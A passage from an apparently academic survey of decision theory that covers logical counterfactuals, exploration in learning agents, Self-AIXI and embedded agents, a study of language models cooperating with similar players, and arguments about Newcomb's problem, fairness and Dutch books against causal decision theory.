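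*Logical Induction* (2016) supplied one. A logical inductor is a program that sets a price between 0 and 1 for each mathematical sentence and keeps revising it. The price is like that of a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. By definition, no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. Conditional prices are ratios, like the conditional probabilities in Jeffrey's rule.

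The answer depends on when the agent makes the supposition. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that the twin's program is in another programming language, so the agent needs time to see that the two programs are equivalent. With some made-up prices, its view might change as follows:

| What the agent has worked out | Twin cooperates, given that the agent cooperates | Twin cooperates, given that the agent defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
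|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| The programs are almost certainly equivalent | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.02 |
| It will cooperate | 1 | 0/0 | 2 | undefined |

The agent defects if it stops to choose at the first stage and cooperates if it stops at the second. By the third stage, it can't evaluate defecting.

The estimates can go wrong even before a price reaches zero. Suppose Emmy's price for "A() returns 'five'" has fallen to 0.001, with 0.0002 for cases where she gets $5 and 0.0008 for cases where she gets nothing. Conditioning then values the $5 bill at $1. The price for "five, and nothing" should be 0, but the error is less than a tenth of a cent on a $1 ticket, so traders have little to gain by correcting it. The inductor's errors shrink over time, but Emmy divides by the price of the supposition, which also shrinks, so her estimates may not improve.

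*Logical Induction* proves that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence yields a logical inductor for the theory with that sentence added as an axiom. This guarantee is reassuring if the sentence is consistent with the other axioms. But if A() returns "ten", adding "A() returns 'five'" makes the axioms inconsistent, and the guarantee then does not usefully constrain the prices.

The agent could condition on each output using the prices it had at some earlier stage. But at that stage it may not have known which other programs were related to its own, and finding out takes the same kind of reasoning that reveals its output. Nobody has a general rule for choosing the stage. A better choice of stage also would not by itself solve the Troll Bridge problem, because the agent would still be conditioning on its output.

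### Forgetting part of what is known

Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* proposes avoiding impossible suppositions by having the agent forget some of what it knows. If only one action is consistent with everything Emmy knows, she has no real decision to make. She should therefore set aside some of what she knows about herself until several complete and consistent situations remain, then compare those.

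When choosing between the two bills, Emmy forgets everything about herself except that she takes the $5 with some probability p and otherwise takes the $10. Her expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is 0, so she takes the $10. No contradiction arises because she has forgotten that she maximises money.

A harder case is a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. A perfect predictor puts the million in its box if and only if she predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing the money. An agent that sees the million and knows all this can infer that it will take one box. Leong would have it forget both its decision and what it sees. Two kinds of agent are then possible, one that sees the million and takes one box, and one that sees an empty box and takes both. The first gets $1,000,000 and the second $1,000, so it should take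 one box. (There is a complication, because the predictor has to know how a two-boxer would respond to a full box that no two-boxer ever sees. Leong has her simulate the agent's response to an input that represents this situation.)

An agent can also forget too much. Suppose that after taking one box or both, it gets a second choice, which is between $1,000 and $2,000 if it took one box and between nothing and $10 million if it took both. If it forgets how it makes decisions, "take one box" no longer has a single payoff. Leong proposes comparing policies that cover all the choices, and the best policy here is to take both boxes and then the $10 million.

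Forgetting removes the contradiction, but Leong gives only an informal rule for what to forget. To evaluate "five", Emmy replaces A() with another program that returns "five" and resembles A() in ways that Leong does not specify. Forgetting the wrong fact can make an agent misjudge the consequences of its action. In the smoking lesion case, an agent that forgot whether it felt the urge to smoke would again treat smoking as evidence of the lesion.

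### Doing without the impossible case

A more radical view is that there is no fact about what would have happened if Emmy had acted differently. She takes one sequence of actions and makes one sequence of observations. While she is deciding, she doesn't know which action she will take, so she can choose by comparing conditionals of the form "if I take this, I get that", which don't describe an impossible world. These can be material conditionals, as in proof-based UDT, or conditional beliefs.

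On this view, it is hard to say that anyone made a mistake. Suppose Emmy takes the $5, and an observer with a faster computer had already worked out that she would. For the observer, every material conditional that begins "if Emmy takes the $10" is true, so none of them shows that she should have taken it. The conditionals were useful only to someone who did not yet know what she would do, so two observers with different computing power can disagree about her options without either being wrong. Spurious proofs are also still a danger, and an agent that uses the chicken rule to block them faces the Troll Bridge problem.

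Another approach is to keep the hypotheticals but change what they suppose. Suppose a robot reads its own source code, finds that it is A, and takes the $10. If it had taken the $5, its source code would have been different, B, and it would have read B instead. This situation is consistent. A proof that A() returns "ten" then causes no contradiction, because it doesn't apply to a robot that runs B. The robot's code depends on its policy, in the sense that a different policy would have required different code.

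This moves the change into the past, since the programmers would have had to write B. It is then unclear how much else would have been different. Suppose the robot has seen the same two bills a hundred times and has learned that the $10 is better. The most likely world where its program still takes the $5 might be a very unusual one, where the $5 comes with a $100 bonus. If the robot evaluates taking the $5 by what happens in that world, it takes the $5. Like the EDT agent in the smoking lesion case, it treats its action as evidence about its world.

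A defender can answer that a program which maximises money and still takes the $5 is stranger than one that doesn't always maximise money. The robot could therefore suppose a very small change, such as a copy of A with one extra line that makes it take the $5 in this situation. This is close to an intervention in a causal model, and it gives the right answer for the bills. But an extra line of code is a dumb reason to cross a bridge, so a troll could punish the robot for crossing. If another team independently built a twin that runs A, the twin would not have the extra line. The robot would then suppose that it defects while its twin cooperates, which is the combination FDT was meant to rule out.

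## Learning what actions lead to

An agent that faces the same choice many times can try its options and remember what followed. It then doesn't have to suppose anything impossible, because it eventually takes each action. Experience can also replace some of the inputs that someone must supply for the other approaches, such as a ranking of worlds or a graph. But the agent learns only about the actions it takes, under the conditions in which it takes them.

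### False beliefs that last

Suppose Emmy chooses between the two bills every day and is certain from the start that the $10 is a worthless forgery. She takes the $5 each time and gets $5, as she expected. Her belief is false, but she never sees anything that contradicts it. The agent with the spurious proof was stuck in the same way. Demski and Garrabrant point out that other spurious counterfactuals can also last because the agent never gets the feedback that would correct them.

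If Emmy is less than certain, she may have a reason to check. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the $10 is real, and she will face the choice 100 times. Trying the $10 once costs her $4 on average (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5). If it turns out to be real, she gains an extra $5 in each of the other 99 rounds, so the expected gain from those rounds is 0.1 × 99 × 5 = $49.50, and she tries it. But suppose she also thinks there is a 1% chance that touching the $10 will cost her $10,000. That adds an expected loss of $100, and she never touches the bill. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* discusses "dogmatic beliefs" of this kind, on which any change of behaviour would end in catastrophe, and notes that the value of new information is often too small to overcome them.

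A common remedy is random exploration, also called epsilon-exploration. If Emmy picks a bill at random in 1% of rounds, she takes the $10 about once in 200 rounds even while she thinks it is worthless. The first time she does, she learns it is real. After that she takes the $5 only when exploring, which costs her 2.5 cents per round on average.

Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore. If Emmy could, she might conclude that the $10 is real in exploratory rounds and worthless in all the others. With this precaution, and enough similar choices, an agent can eventually learn realistic counterfactuals, provided that its hypotheses can describe the world it is in. (The troll under the bridge causes trouble even then, because it punishes exploration itself.)

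Exploration can also be ruinous if Emmy's fear of a catastrophe is justified. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) measures the benefits and drawbacks of caution. Its agents repeatedly choose between two levers. One lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the lever that gives rewards more often also has some chance of losing the agent 1,000.

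A Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky and updates it. An infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability, but works out how much each lever would earn on average in the safe world and in the risky world, then chooses the lever with the better worst-case average. In the table, regret is how much less an agent can expect to earn than one that knows which world it is in.

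| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starts 99% sure of risk | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starts 1% sure of risk | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, starts 1% sure of risk | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did well in risky worlds without needing a good estimate of the risk. But in safe worlds, its median regret was equal to that of pulling the worse lever 99 times, at 0.4 per pull. Like Emmy, it was stuck because it avoided the lever with the higher reward.

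### Acting once and acting reliably

An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from safe exploration. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that explores at random applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone with too much integrity to steal, and is either an excellent judge of character or able to read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may still hire an agent that would steal only while exploring, because such a theft may be impossible to predict or, as a one-off, not worth punishing.

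Suppose a night's work pays $200 and a theft brings in another $1,000. The agent gets the job and steals on a few exploratory nights. Its records show $1,200 for nights when it steals and $200 for the others, so it concludes that stealing is better. But if it made a habit of stealing, the interviewer would see this in its code and not hire it, so it would earn nothing. The records accurately show what happens when a generally honest guard steals once, but they contain no data on applicants who reliably steal.

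According to Demski and Garrabrant, examples that go wrong in this way seem to involve something else in the environment that behaves like the agent, such as a similar agent or a good model of it. Newcomb's problem is one. Aryal and colleagues use a version with $1 in the clear box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor reads the agent's policy, which here is the probability p that it takes one box. A perfect predictor foresees one-boxing with the same probability p, but can't foresee which way the agent's random choice will go in a given round. If an agent plays many rounds and records its average winnings from each action, it finds:

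| One-boxing rate | Average after taking one box | Average after taking both | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $9.90 | $10.90 | $9.91 |
| 50% | $5.00 | $6.00 | $5.50 |
| 1% | $0.10 | $1.10 | $1.09 |

In every row, taking both boxes looks $1 better. An agent that moves towards the action with the higher average payoff will so take both boxes more and more often, and its income will fall from nearly $10 a round to about $1. To notice the mistake, it would have to compare its total income under different policies. If the predictor could also foresee each random choice, the same learner would record $10 for one box and $1 for both, and learn to take one.

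Aryal and colleagues cite a general 2021 result by James Bell and others about reinforcement learners, which are agents that learn from rewards. In Newcomb-like environments, where rewards can depend directly on the policy, reinforcement learners that learn a value for each action can settle only on policies that are ratifiable in Jeffrey's sense, such as two-boxing here. They may never settle on the best policy.

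The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this trap by scoring whole policies. Aryal and colleagues varied the predictor's accuracy, α, from 0.5 (a random guess) to 1. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). Always taking one box therefore earns 10α on average and always taking both earns 11 − 10α, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the better policy on each side of that threshold and earned the best possible average reward.

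This is a success for choosing between policies, but it isn't evidence about learning. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, and Aryal and colleagues say that it had nothing to learn. The worst-case rule also made no difference. The only uncertainty about the world was ordinary chance, so an agent that compared the same policies by their average payoff would have made the same choices.

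### Learning from an expert's choices

An agent might learn from recordings of someone who already knows what to do, instead of trying every action itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an error that such an agent can make when it then acts for itself. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and opens that box every time. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

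A model trained on these recordings learns that people open each box half the time, and that whoever opens a box finds the prize:

P(box 1) = 1/2 and P(prize | box 1) = 1, and the same for box 2.

These are good predictions about the expert. Suppose an agent now uses the model to choose a box. The model gives each box a probability of 1/2, so the agent chooses at random and picks box 1. Before looking inside, it conditions on that choice and expects the prize with probability 1. It would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the agent takes its own action as evidence about the world.

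Their remedy is to treat the agent's action as an intervention, which cuts the link from the prize's location to the choice of box. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize. The probability that θ is 1 then stays at 1/2 after the agent chooses, so

P(prize | do(box 1)) = P(prize | box 1, θ = 1) × 1/2 + P(prize | box 1, θ = 2) × 1/2 = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

The calculation requires knowing that the location of the prize influenced the expert's choice. If opening a box made the prize appear there, the recordings would look the same and the right answer would be 1. As with smoking and the lesion, the data fit two graphs that imply different choices.

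Conditioning fails here because the model learned from the actions of someone better informed than the agent. If it had learned from the agent's own coin tosses, half of them would have led to a frog, and conditioning would also have given 1/2. So the example is a strong objection to an agent conditioning on its own action using someone else's record, but not to conditioning in general.

The error can get worse over repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated a row of five levers, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An agent that imitates the expert starts with a probability of 20% that lever 3 is the best. Suppose it happens to pull lever 3 and wins nothing:

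| | Probability that lever 3 is best |
|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% |
| Afterwards, treating the pull as evidence | 33% |
| Afterwards, treating the pull as an intervention | 8% |

The agent that treats its own pull as evidence becomes more confident that lever 3 is the best after pulling it and losing. If lever 3 is the best, an expert is six times as likely to pull it, but a loss is only a third as likely. In one of three simulated runs, this agent pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, though lever 1 was the best. In another it mostly pulled lever 2. In all three runs where the agent treated its pulls as interventions, it tried several levers and ended up mostly pulling lever 1. Six runs only illustrate the difference, which the arithmetic explains.

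An agent that imitates the expert in this corrected way also explores without added randomness. In each round, it picks a hypothesis about which lever is best, with probability equal to its current confidence in it, and acts as the expert would if the hypothesis were true. This exploration method is called Thompson sampling. The agent experiments less as it becomes more certain which lever is best.

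Language models face a version of the same problem, since they learn from text by people who often knew things that the text doesn't mention. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that answers a question about the menu with "cheeseburgers". If it treats its own answer as it would a person's, it will take that answer as evidence that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The effect is large unless the rest of the conversation reveals the missing facts.

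They also propose a way to remove the error through training. The agent chooses an action and training continues from that action, but an expert who knows the hidden facts also reveals what they would have done. The agent's penalty depends on how much probability it gave to the expert's action. The agent learns to predict the expert after a history of its own uninformed choices, so it stops treating those choices as informed.

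This training needs an expert to be available. With recordings alone, it fails once the agent does something the recorded expert did not, because the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that begins with the agent's action doesn't help, since the hidden facts may have been different in that one. Ortega and colleagues leave this problem open and point out that more recordings would not solve it.

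### Agents that predict their own actions

Ortega and colleagues hold that an agent should learn from the effects of its actions and not from the actions themselves. Later theoretical work on agents that predict their own behaviour partly takes the opposite view. Much of this work modifies AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which exists outside the environment it acts on.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, also has beliefs about which policy it is running. It predicts how it will behave later and chooses the best next action given that prediction. As it observes itself making these improved choices, it comes to expect more of them, so in effect it plans further ahead. Under certain assumptions, its behaviour approaches AIXI's. It keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it never treats its own actions as evidence about the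 environment.

One of those assumptions is that Self-AIXI's real policy is among the policies it considers possible. This is hard to arrange because the policy depends on the agent's beliefs, which must in turn cover the policy. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, solve the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that use the device. They build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for agents who are uncertain which strategies in the class they face. They use this class to construct a self-predicting agent whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent. They also prove that players who use Thompson sampling in a game with unknown rules come close to a Nash equilibrium,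 where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

Joint AIXI uses a single probability distribution for the whole sequence of its actions and percepts (what it observes and the rewards it gets). When the agent takes an action, it therefore gives more weight to programs that would have produced that action, and these programs may predict different percepts from the others. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* examines whether such an agent can still learn how its environment responds to it.

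In the paper's simple test environment, each action is 0 or 1, and the next percept copies it. The paper proves that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's distribution fails to learn this. The probability it gives to the correct percepts up to time t, given the actions, shrinks towards zero as t grows. Ordinary AIXI's distribution keeps this probability above a fixed positive number because one of its hypotheses is that percepts copy actions.

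A small change, normalising the distribution, restores much of the learning. Some programs stop without producing more output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Normalising divides each probability by their total so they add up to 1. The probability that joint AIXI's distribution gives to the correct next percept then approaches 1 in every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the agent takes.

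It is unclear how much the negative result matters in practice. The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, using a sequence that no program could compute. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so the proof doesn't show that the agent would behave badly. Nobody had settled whether normalising also helps in environments that involve chance, but the paper describes this as unlikely.

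### When a choice is evidence about other agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also describes agents that use one distribution for actions and percepts. Each of their hypotheses is a whole universe that includes the agent. The paper considers treating actions as interventions but uses conditioning instead, for two reasons. Conditioning gives similar agents ways to cooperate, and it fits current predictive models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. A causalist would reject the first reason because it assumes that similar agents ought to cooperate. The second is a matter of convenience, and Ortega and colleagues' training method partly addresses it.

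The paper shows how cooperation could arise through learning. Two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly with the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each cares only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each gives some prior probability, α, to "the other player runs my policy" and the rest to "the other player's policy is an independent draw from the same pool". Let m be the prior probability that a policy from the pool would have made all the moves seen so far. If the agents have defected in every round, each one's probability that the other is a copy is

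α / (α + (1 − α)m).

An agent cooperates once the probability that it is playing a copy of itself exceeds 1/2. Suppose that α is 10% and that m halves in each of the first few rounds. The probability of a copy is then 47% after three rounds and 64% after four, so both agents defect four times and then cooperate. If the pool contains so many habitual defectors that m never gets low enough, both agents defect forever.

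Because the agents are identical, their moves match in every round. This is equally compatible with the hypothesis that each agent's move causes the other's. The paper also describes a more conventional agent that considers only causal links between its actions and what it observes. This agent can learn to cooperate too, because it comes to believe that its environment copies its moves. That belief is false, but nothing either agent observes contradicts it. Such experience can therefore lead an agent to cooperate without settling whether its move causes the twin's or is only evidence of it.

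Language models differ in how they treat similarity. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, then asked them to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, taking ten samples of each decision. When similarity wasn't mentioned, all but GPT-4o defected nearly every time. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of samples at a score of 80%, but in none at 100%. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout. In their written reasoning, some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, while others treated the other player's decision as independent, as CDT does. Because the models were responding to a description,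 the results show how they interpret similarity but don't test whether they could learn its consequences by playing.

### What such agents believe about actions never taken

The cooperating twins eventually become almost certain that they will cooperate. In the limit, the probability of defecting is zero, so the expected result of defecting is 0/0, as it was for Emmy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines this value by starting from beliefs that give every action a positive probability, letting the probability of the untaken action shrink to zero, and using the limits of the conditional probabilities.

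Suppose the twins both defect with a small probability ε and both cooperate with probability 1 − ε. However small ε is, if one twin defects, the other defects with probability 1. Defecting is therefore worth 1 and cooperating 2, so both cooperate. Now suppose ε is instead the probability that the agent defects while its twin cooperates. As ε shrinks, these beliefs approach the same certainty that both will cooperate, but defecting is worth 3. The limit always gives an answer, but the answer depends on the starting beliefs, which the twins' actual behaviour doesn't determine.

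The paper defines two kinds of equilibrium that reflect this. In an embedded equilibrium, every agent's policy is best according to a shared account of what an untaken action would imply about the other agents. Mutual cooperation between twins qualifies if, under that account, they always choose the same action. Someone has to supply the account, as with the graph for FDT. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent uses its own beliefs, which only have to agree with what actually happens.

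That condition is very weak when agents also have to learn what rewards they will get. The paper proves that in any environment, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some choice of beliefs. Emmy could take the $5 forever because she believes the $10 would ruin her. The same result holds for agents that use only causal links, so treating actions as interventions would not avoid this problem.

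The paper concludes that agents need robust exploration to correct such beliefs, and suggests adapting methods like Thompson sampling to agents whose actions count as evidence. But random exploration could remove the twins' reason to cooperate, as independent random choices did for the agent and its copy in Newcomb's problem. Suppose both twins normally cooperate, but each independently picks a move at random in 1% of rounds. When one defects by chance, the other almost always cooperates, so the average payoff is 2.99 for defecting and 1.99 for cooperating. Twins that went by these averages would both start to defect.

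## How to tell which account of consequences is right

Nobody can observe the result of an action that an agent did not take, so decision theorists often judge an account of consequences by how well its followers do. Twins that cooperate get about 2 per round, while twins that learn from their own records to defect get about 1. By that standard, the defecting twins seem to have misjudged what their actions would lead to.

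### Why aren't two-boxers rich?

One-boxers usually end up richer than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, and they ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they're so smart. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". One-boxers tend to regard this reply as an excuse, and *An introduction to Newcomblike problems* discusses it under that name.

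Lewis wanted to show that a good enough predictor could make rational people poor whatever rationality is. Both sides would then have to agree that winnings don't show which choice is rational. But he found that a follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) can consistently deny that such a predictor is possible. Suppose the predictor announces that she will leave the million only for people she predicts will choose irrationally by EDT's standards. She can't follow this rule consistently. If taking both boxes is irrational, two-boxers will find the million, so taking both is excellent news and therefore rational under EDT. The same contradiction arises if taking one box is irrational. If neither choice is irrational, nobody gets the million, so leaving the $1,000 behind is irrational after all.

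Lewis called the result a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* (Bales 2018) also concludes that the argument from riches does not settle the dispute. But his argument covers only what an EDT agent expects at the moment of choice. If both boxes are transparent, EDT agents take both, so they are predictably poor too.

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow uses the transparent boxes in a dialogue between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Their friend Fred saw $1 million in one box and took it, but left the $1,000 in the other. Erica, who had seen an empty box, thinks Fred chose badly even though he ended up richer than she did. She therefore compares winnings only between people with the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. This rules out comparing her with Fred, but not with Chloe in the usual version of the problem.

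Chloe still thinks the comparison is unfair, because there was more money in front of Erica. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxers win $900,000 on average and two-boxers $101,000. Chloe suggests comparing two-boxers with a one-boxer whose opaque box is full only as often as theirs. That one-boxer would win $100,000 on average, $1,000 less than a two-boxer. But the predictor would then be wrong about this one-boxer 90% of the time, so Chloe is comparing a predictable player with an unpredictable one.

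Her final proposal is to count only the wealth a choice creates, meaning what the player gets minus what the other option would have paid. She and Erica test it on a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor, again right 90% of the time, predicted that the player would take Y, and is empty otherwise.

| Choice | Average winnings | Average from the other option | Wealth created |
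|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,000 | $901,000 | −$1,000 |
| Both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | +$1,000 |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

Chloe takes envelope X and ends up with half as much as Erica, who takes Y. Chloe's measure of success holds the contents of the boxes and envelopes fixed, as causal decision theory (CDT) does. Erica's measure, average winnings, conditions on the choice, as evidential decision theory (EDT) does. Each measure assumes the account of consequences it is supposed to test.

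### What makes a problem fair?

Some complaints of unfairness are clearly justified. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) points out that someone could reward people simply for using a particular decision theory. Followers of other theories would then do worse, so no theory can do best in every problem.

On one natural definition, a problem is fair if the payoffs depend only on what agents do or would do, not on how they decide. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition, since the predictor cares only about the choice, but Troll Bridge is not, since the troll cares why the agent crosses. A causalist can reject the definition because, on the causal view, a payoff that depends on yesterday's prediction is not a reward for today's choice.

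To score agents, we also need a way to swap one for another, which requires the division Demski and Garrabrant describe between an agent and the rest of the world. There can be several ways to make that division. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, if we replace only one twin, a defector scores 1 more than a cooperator would. If we replace both, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. In Newcomb's problem, swapping players after the predictor has filled the boxes favours the two-boxer by $1,000, while swapping them before the prediction favours the one-boxer. We have to decide what depends on the agent's choice before we can say which agent does better.

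### The two-box offer

A two-boxer who ends up with $1,000 has still gained $1,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for a case in which a CDT agent chooses to lose money when it could have walked away. In their example, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy.

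| Seller's prediction | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| He buys box 1 | empty | $3 |
| He buys box 2 | $3 | empty |
| He buys neither | $3 | $3 |

Both believe she is right 75% of the time. If he buys a box, it has only a 25% chance of holding $3, so he loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). An EDT agent therefore buys nothing, and so does an FDT agent.

A CDT agent uses the probabilities he had before taking his own choice into account. At least one box contains money whatever the seller predicted, so his probabilities that box 1 is full and that box 2 is full add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least 1/2. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box, so he buys one. After paying, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty.

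This loss is only an average, but a further offer makes a loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. At that point the CDT agent treats Tuesday's choice like any other future event. He expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, a set of deals that an agent accepts individually although together they guarantee a loss.

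### What causalists can reply

The seller needs to predict a CDT agent only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection that nobody could predict one well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least 5 cents by buying one of them, but loses 5.5 cents on average. So Neal's argument that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the agent doesn't remove the problem. People are often predictable enough in games like this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against humans and won 61% more often than it lost.

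The buyer could toss a coin to choose a box, but standard CDT permits this only when the boxes look equally good, and even then does not require it. The seller could also empty both boxes if she saw him toss a coin. Tossing it would cause him to lose, so a CDT agent would choose a box without tossing the coin.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, gives a better reply. He thinks the option an agent chooses should look best given its beliefs at the time of choice, not the beliefs it had before deliberating. A buyer who is about to take one box thinks the other is probably full, and a buyer who is about to take neither finds both attractive, so the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average, does better than an EDT agent and has no reason to pay on Monday.

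If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz considers two replies, that buying nothing is still better than buying a box, and that rationality does not determine what to do here. On either reply, CDT would not recommend the losing purchase. But on the second, a deterministic program that has to do something would have no guidance whenever the seller has read its code.

A causalist could also accept the sure loss as the result of a change in perspective. A CDT agent would pay to commit to one-boxing before the prediction but would take both boxes afterwards, once it has lost causal influence over the box. An EDT agent similarly changes its mind about transparent boxes once it sees what is inside. But Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the agent neither loses influence nor learns anything of this kind between Monday and Tuesday.

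They also consider changing CDT so that an agent follows on Tuesday the policy it would have chosen on Monday. This would save the $0.20, but the agent would still buy a box if there were no Monday offer. It is also unclear how far back the agent should go. If the agent decided whether to eat a peppermint before a predictor examined the agent, should it now take one box because it would have committed to one-boxing when it made that earlier decision?

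A more promising change is to give the buyer several probability distributions instead of one, and have him judge each option by its worst average result. Each box is probably empty under at least one distribution, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is $1,000 better under every distribution, so he still takes both. This avoids the loss, but it gives up the usual rule of maximising expected utility with a single probability distribution.

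Schwarz finds another case, from Gallow, more troubling. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one in the cycle. The predictor puts nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next one and a debt of $100 in the one before. Suppose the agent has taken A. If it is about to switch to B, then A probably holds the debt, and switching avoids it. If it is about to keep A, then B probably holds $100, and switching gains it. Either way, switching looks $40 better after the fee. A CDT agent therefore switches, and if the predictor is never wrong, it always loses $60. An EDT agent keeps its box and breaks even.

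Schwarz answers that the set-up favours EDT agents. The predictor foresees that a CDT agent will switch, so she puts the debt in the first box it takes. An EDT agent finds nothing in its first box. Lewis gives the same reply to the argument from riches, so anyone who rejects his reply will probably reject Schwarz's too.

### Should the two expectations agree?

According to *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski can construct a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. For example, in one version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds $1, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor is perfect. A CDT agent that thinks there is a 10% chance it will take one box expects $10 conditional on doing so. But when it considers the effects of taking one box, it uses its present 10% probability that the opaque box is full, and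 expects only 0.1 × $10 = $1.

A bookmaker can exploit the difference:

1. Before the choice, he offers a bet that pays the agent's winnings minus $1 if it takes one box, and nothing otherwise.
2. At this point the agent is only forecasting its choice, so it values the bet at 0.1 × ($10 − $1) = $0.90. It buys the bet for $0.20.
3. When the agent chooses, it reasons causally. It expects to win $1 if it takes one box, so the bet looks worthless. If it takes both, the bet pays nothing.
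4. The bookmaker offers $0.10 for the bet, and the agent sells it.

The agent loses 10 cents whichever action it takes. The trick works only if the agent is unsure what it will do. *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a post about an earlier version of the argument, notes that the loss is proportional to the probability of the action. A two-boxer who is certain to take both boxes would never buy the bet. The post also expresses uncertainty about how much weight to give a Dutch book.

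Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the two expectations should agree, and an agent could make them agree by changing either one. In the smoking lesion case, noticing the urge to smoke changes what the agent expects given that it smokes, but doesn't change the causal claim. In Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, changing the conditional expectation would mean doubting the predictor, so the argument gives the agent more reason to change the causal expectation.

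### Imposing a theory on everyone

Sjölander complains that decision theorists often call one theory better than another without defining what it means for a theory to do well. He imagines a policy-maker who could teach everyone in a population to follow the same theory, d, and scores the theory by E(U(d)), the average utility that people would then have.

He uses this measure to compare EDT, CDT and his personal decision theory, in which each agent maximises a model of its own counterfactual utility. He makes two assumptions:

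- Agents have correct models of whatever their theory tells them to maximise. In personal decision theory, this means that each agent knows exactly what its own utility would be after each action.
- A theory affects people's utility only through the actions that it makes them take.

With correct models, EDT gives everyone in the population the same advice, and so does CDT as Sjölander defines it. He proves that CDT yields at least as high an average utility as any theory that makes everyone act alike, and that personal decision theory yields at least as high an average as any theory. Suppose 60% of people would have a utility of 1 if they smoked and 0 if they didn't, and the reverse is true of the other 40%. Everyone smokes under CDT, for an average of 0.6, while under personal decision theory only the 60% smoke and the average is 1.

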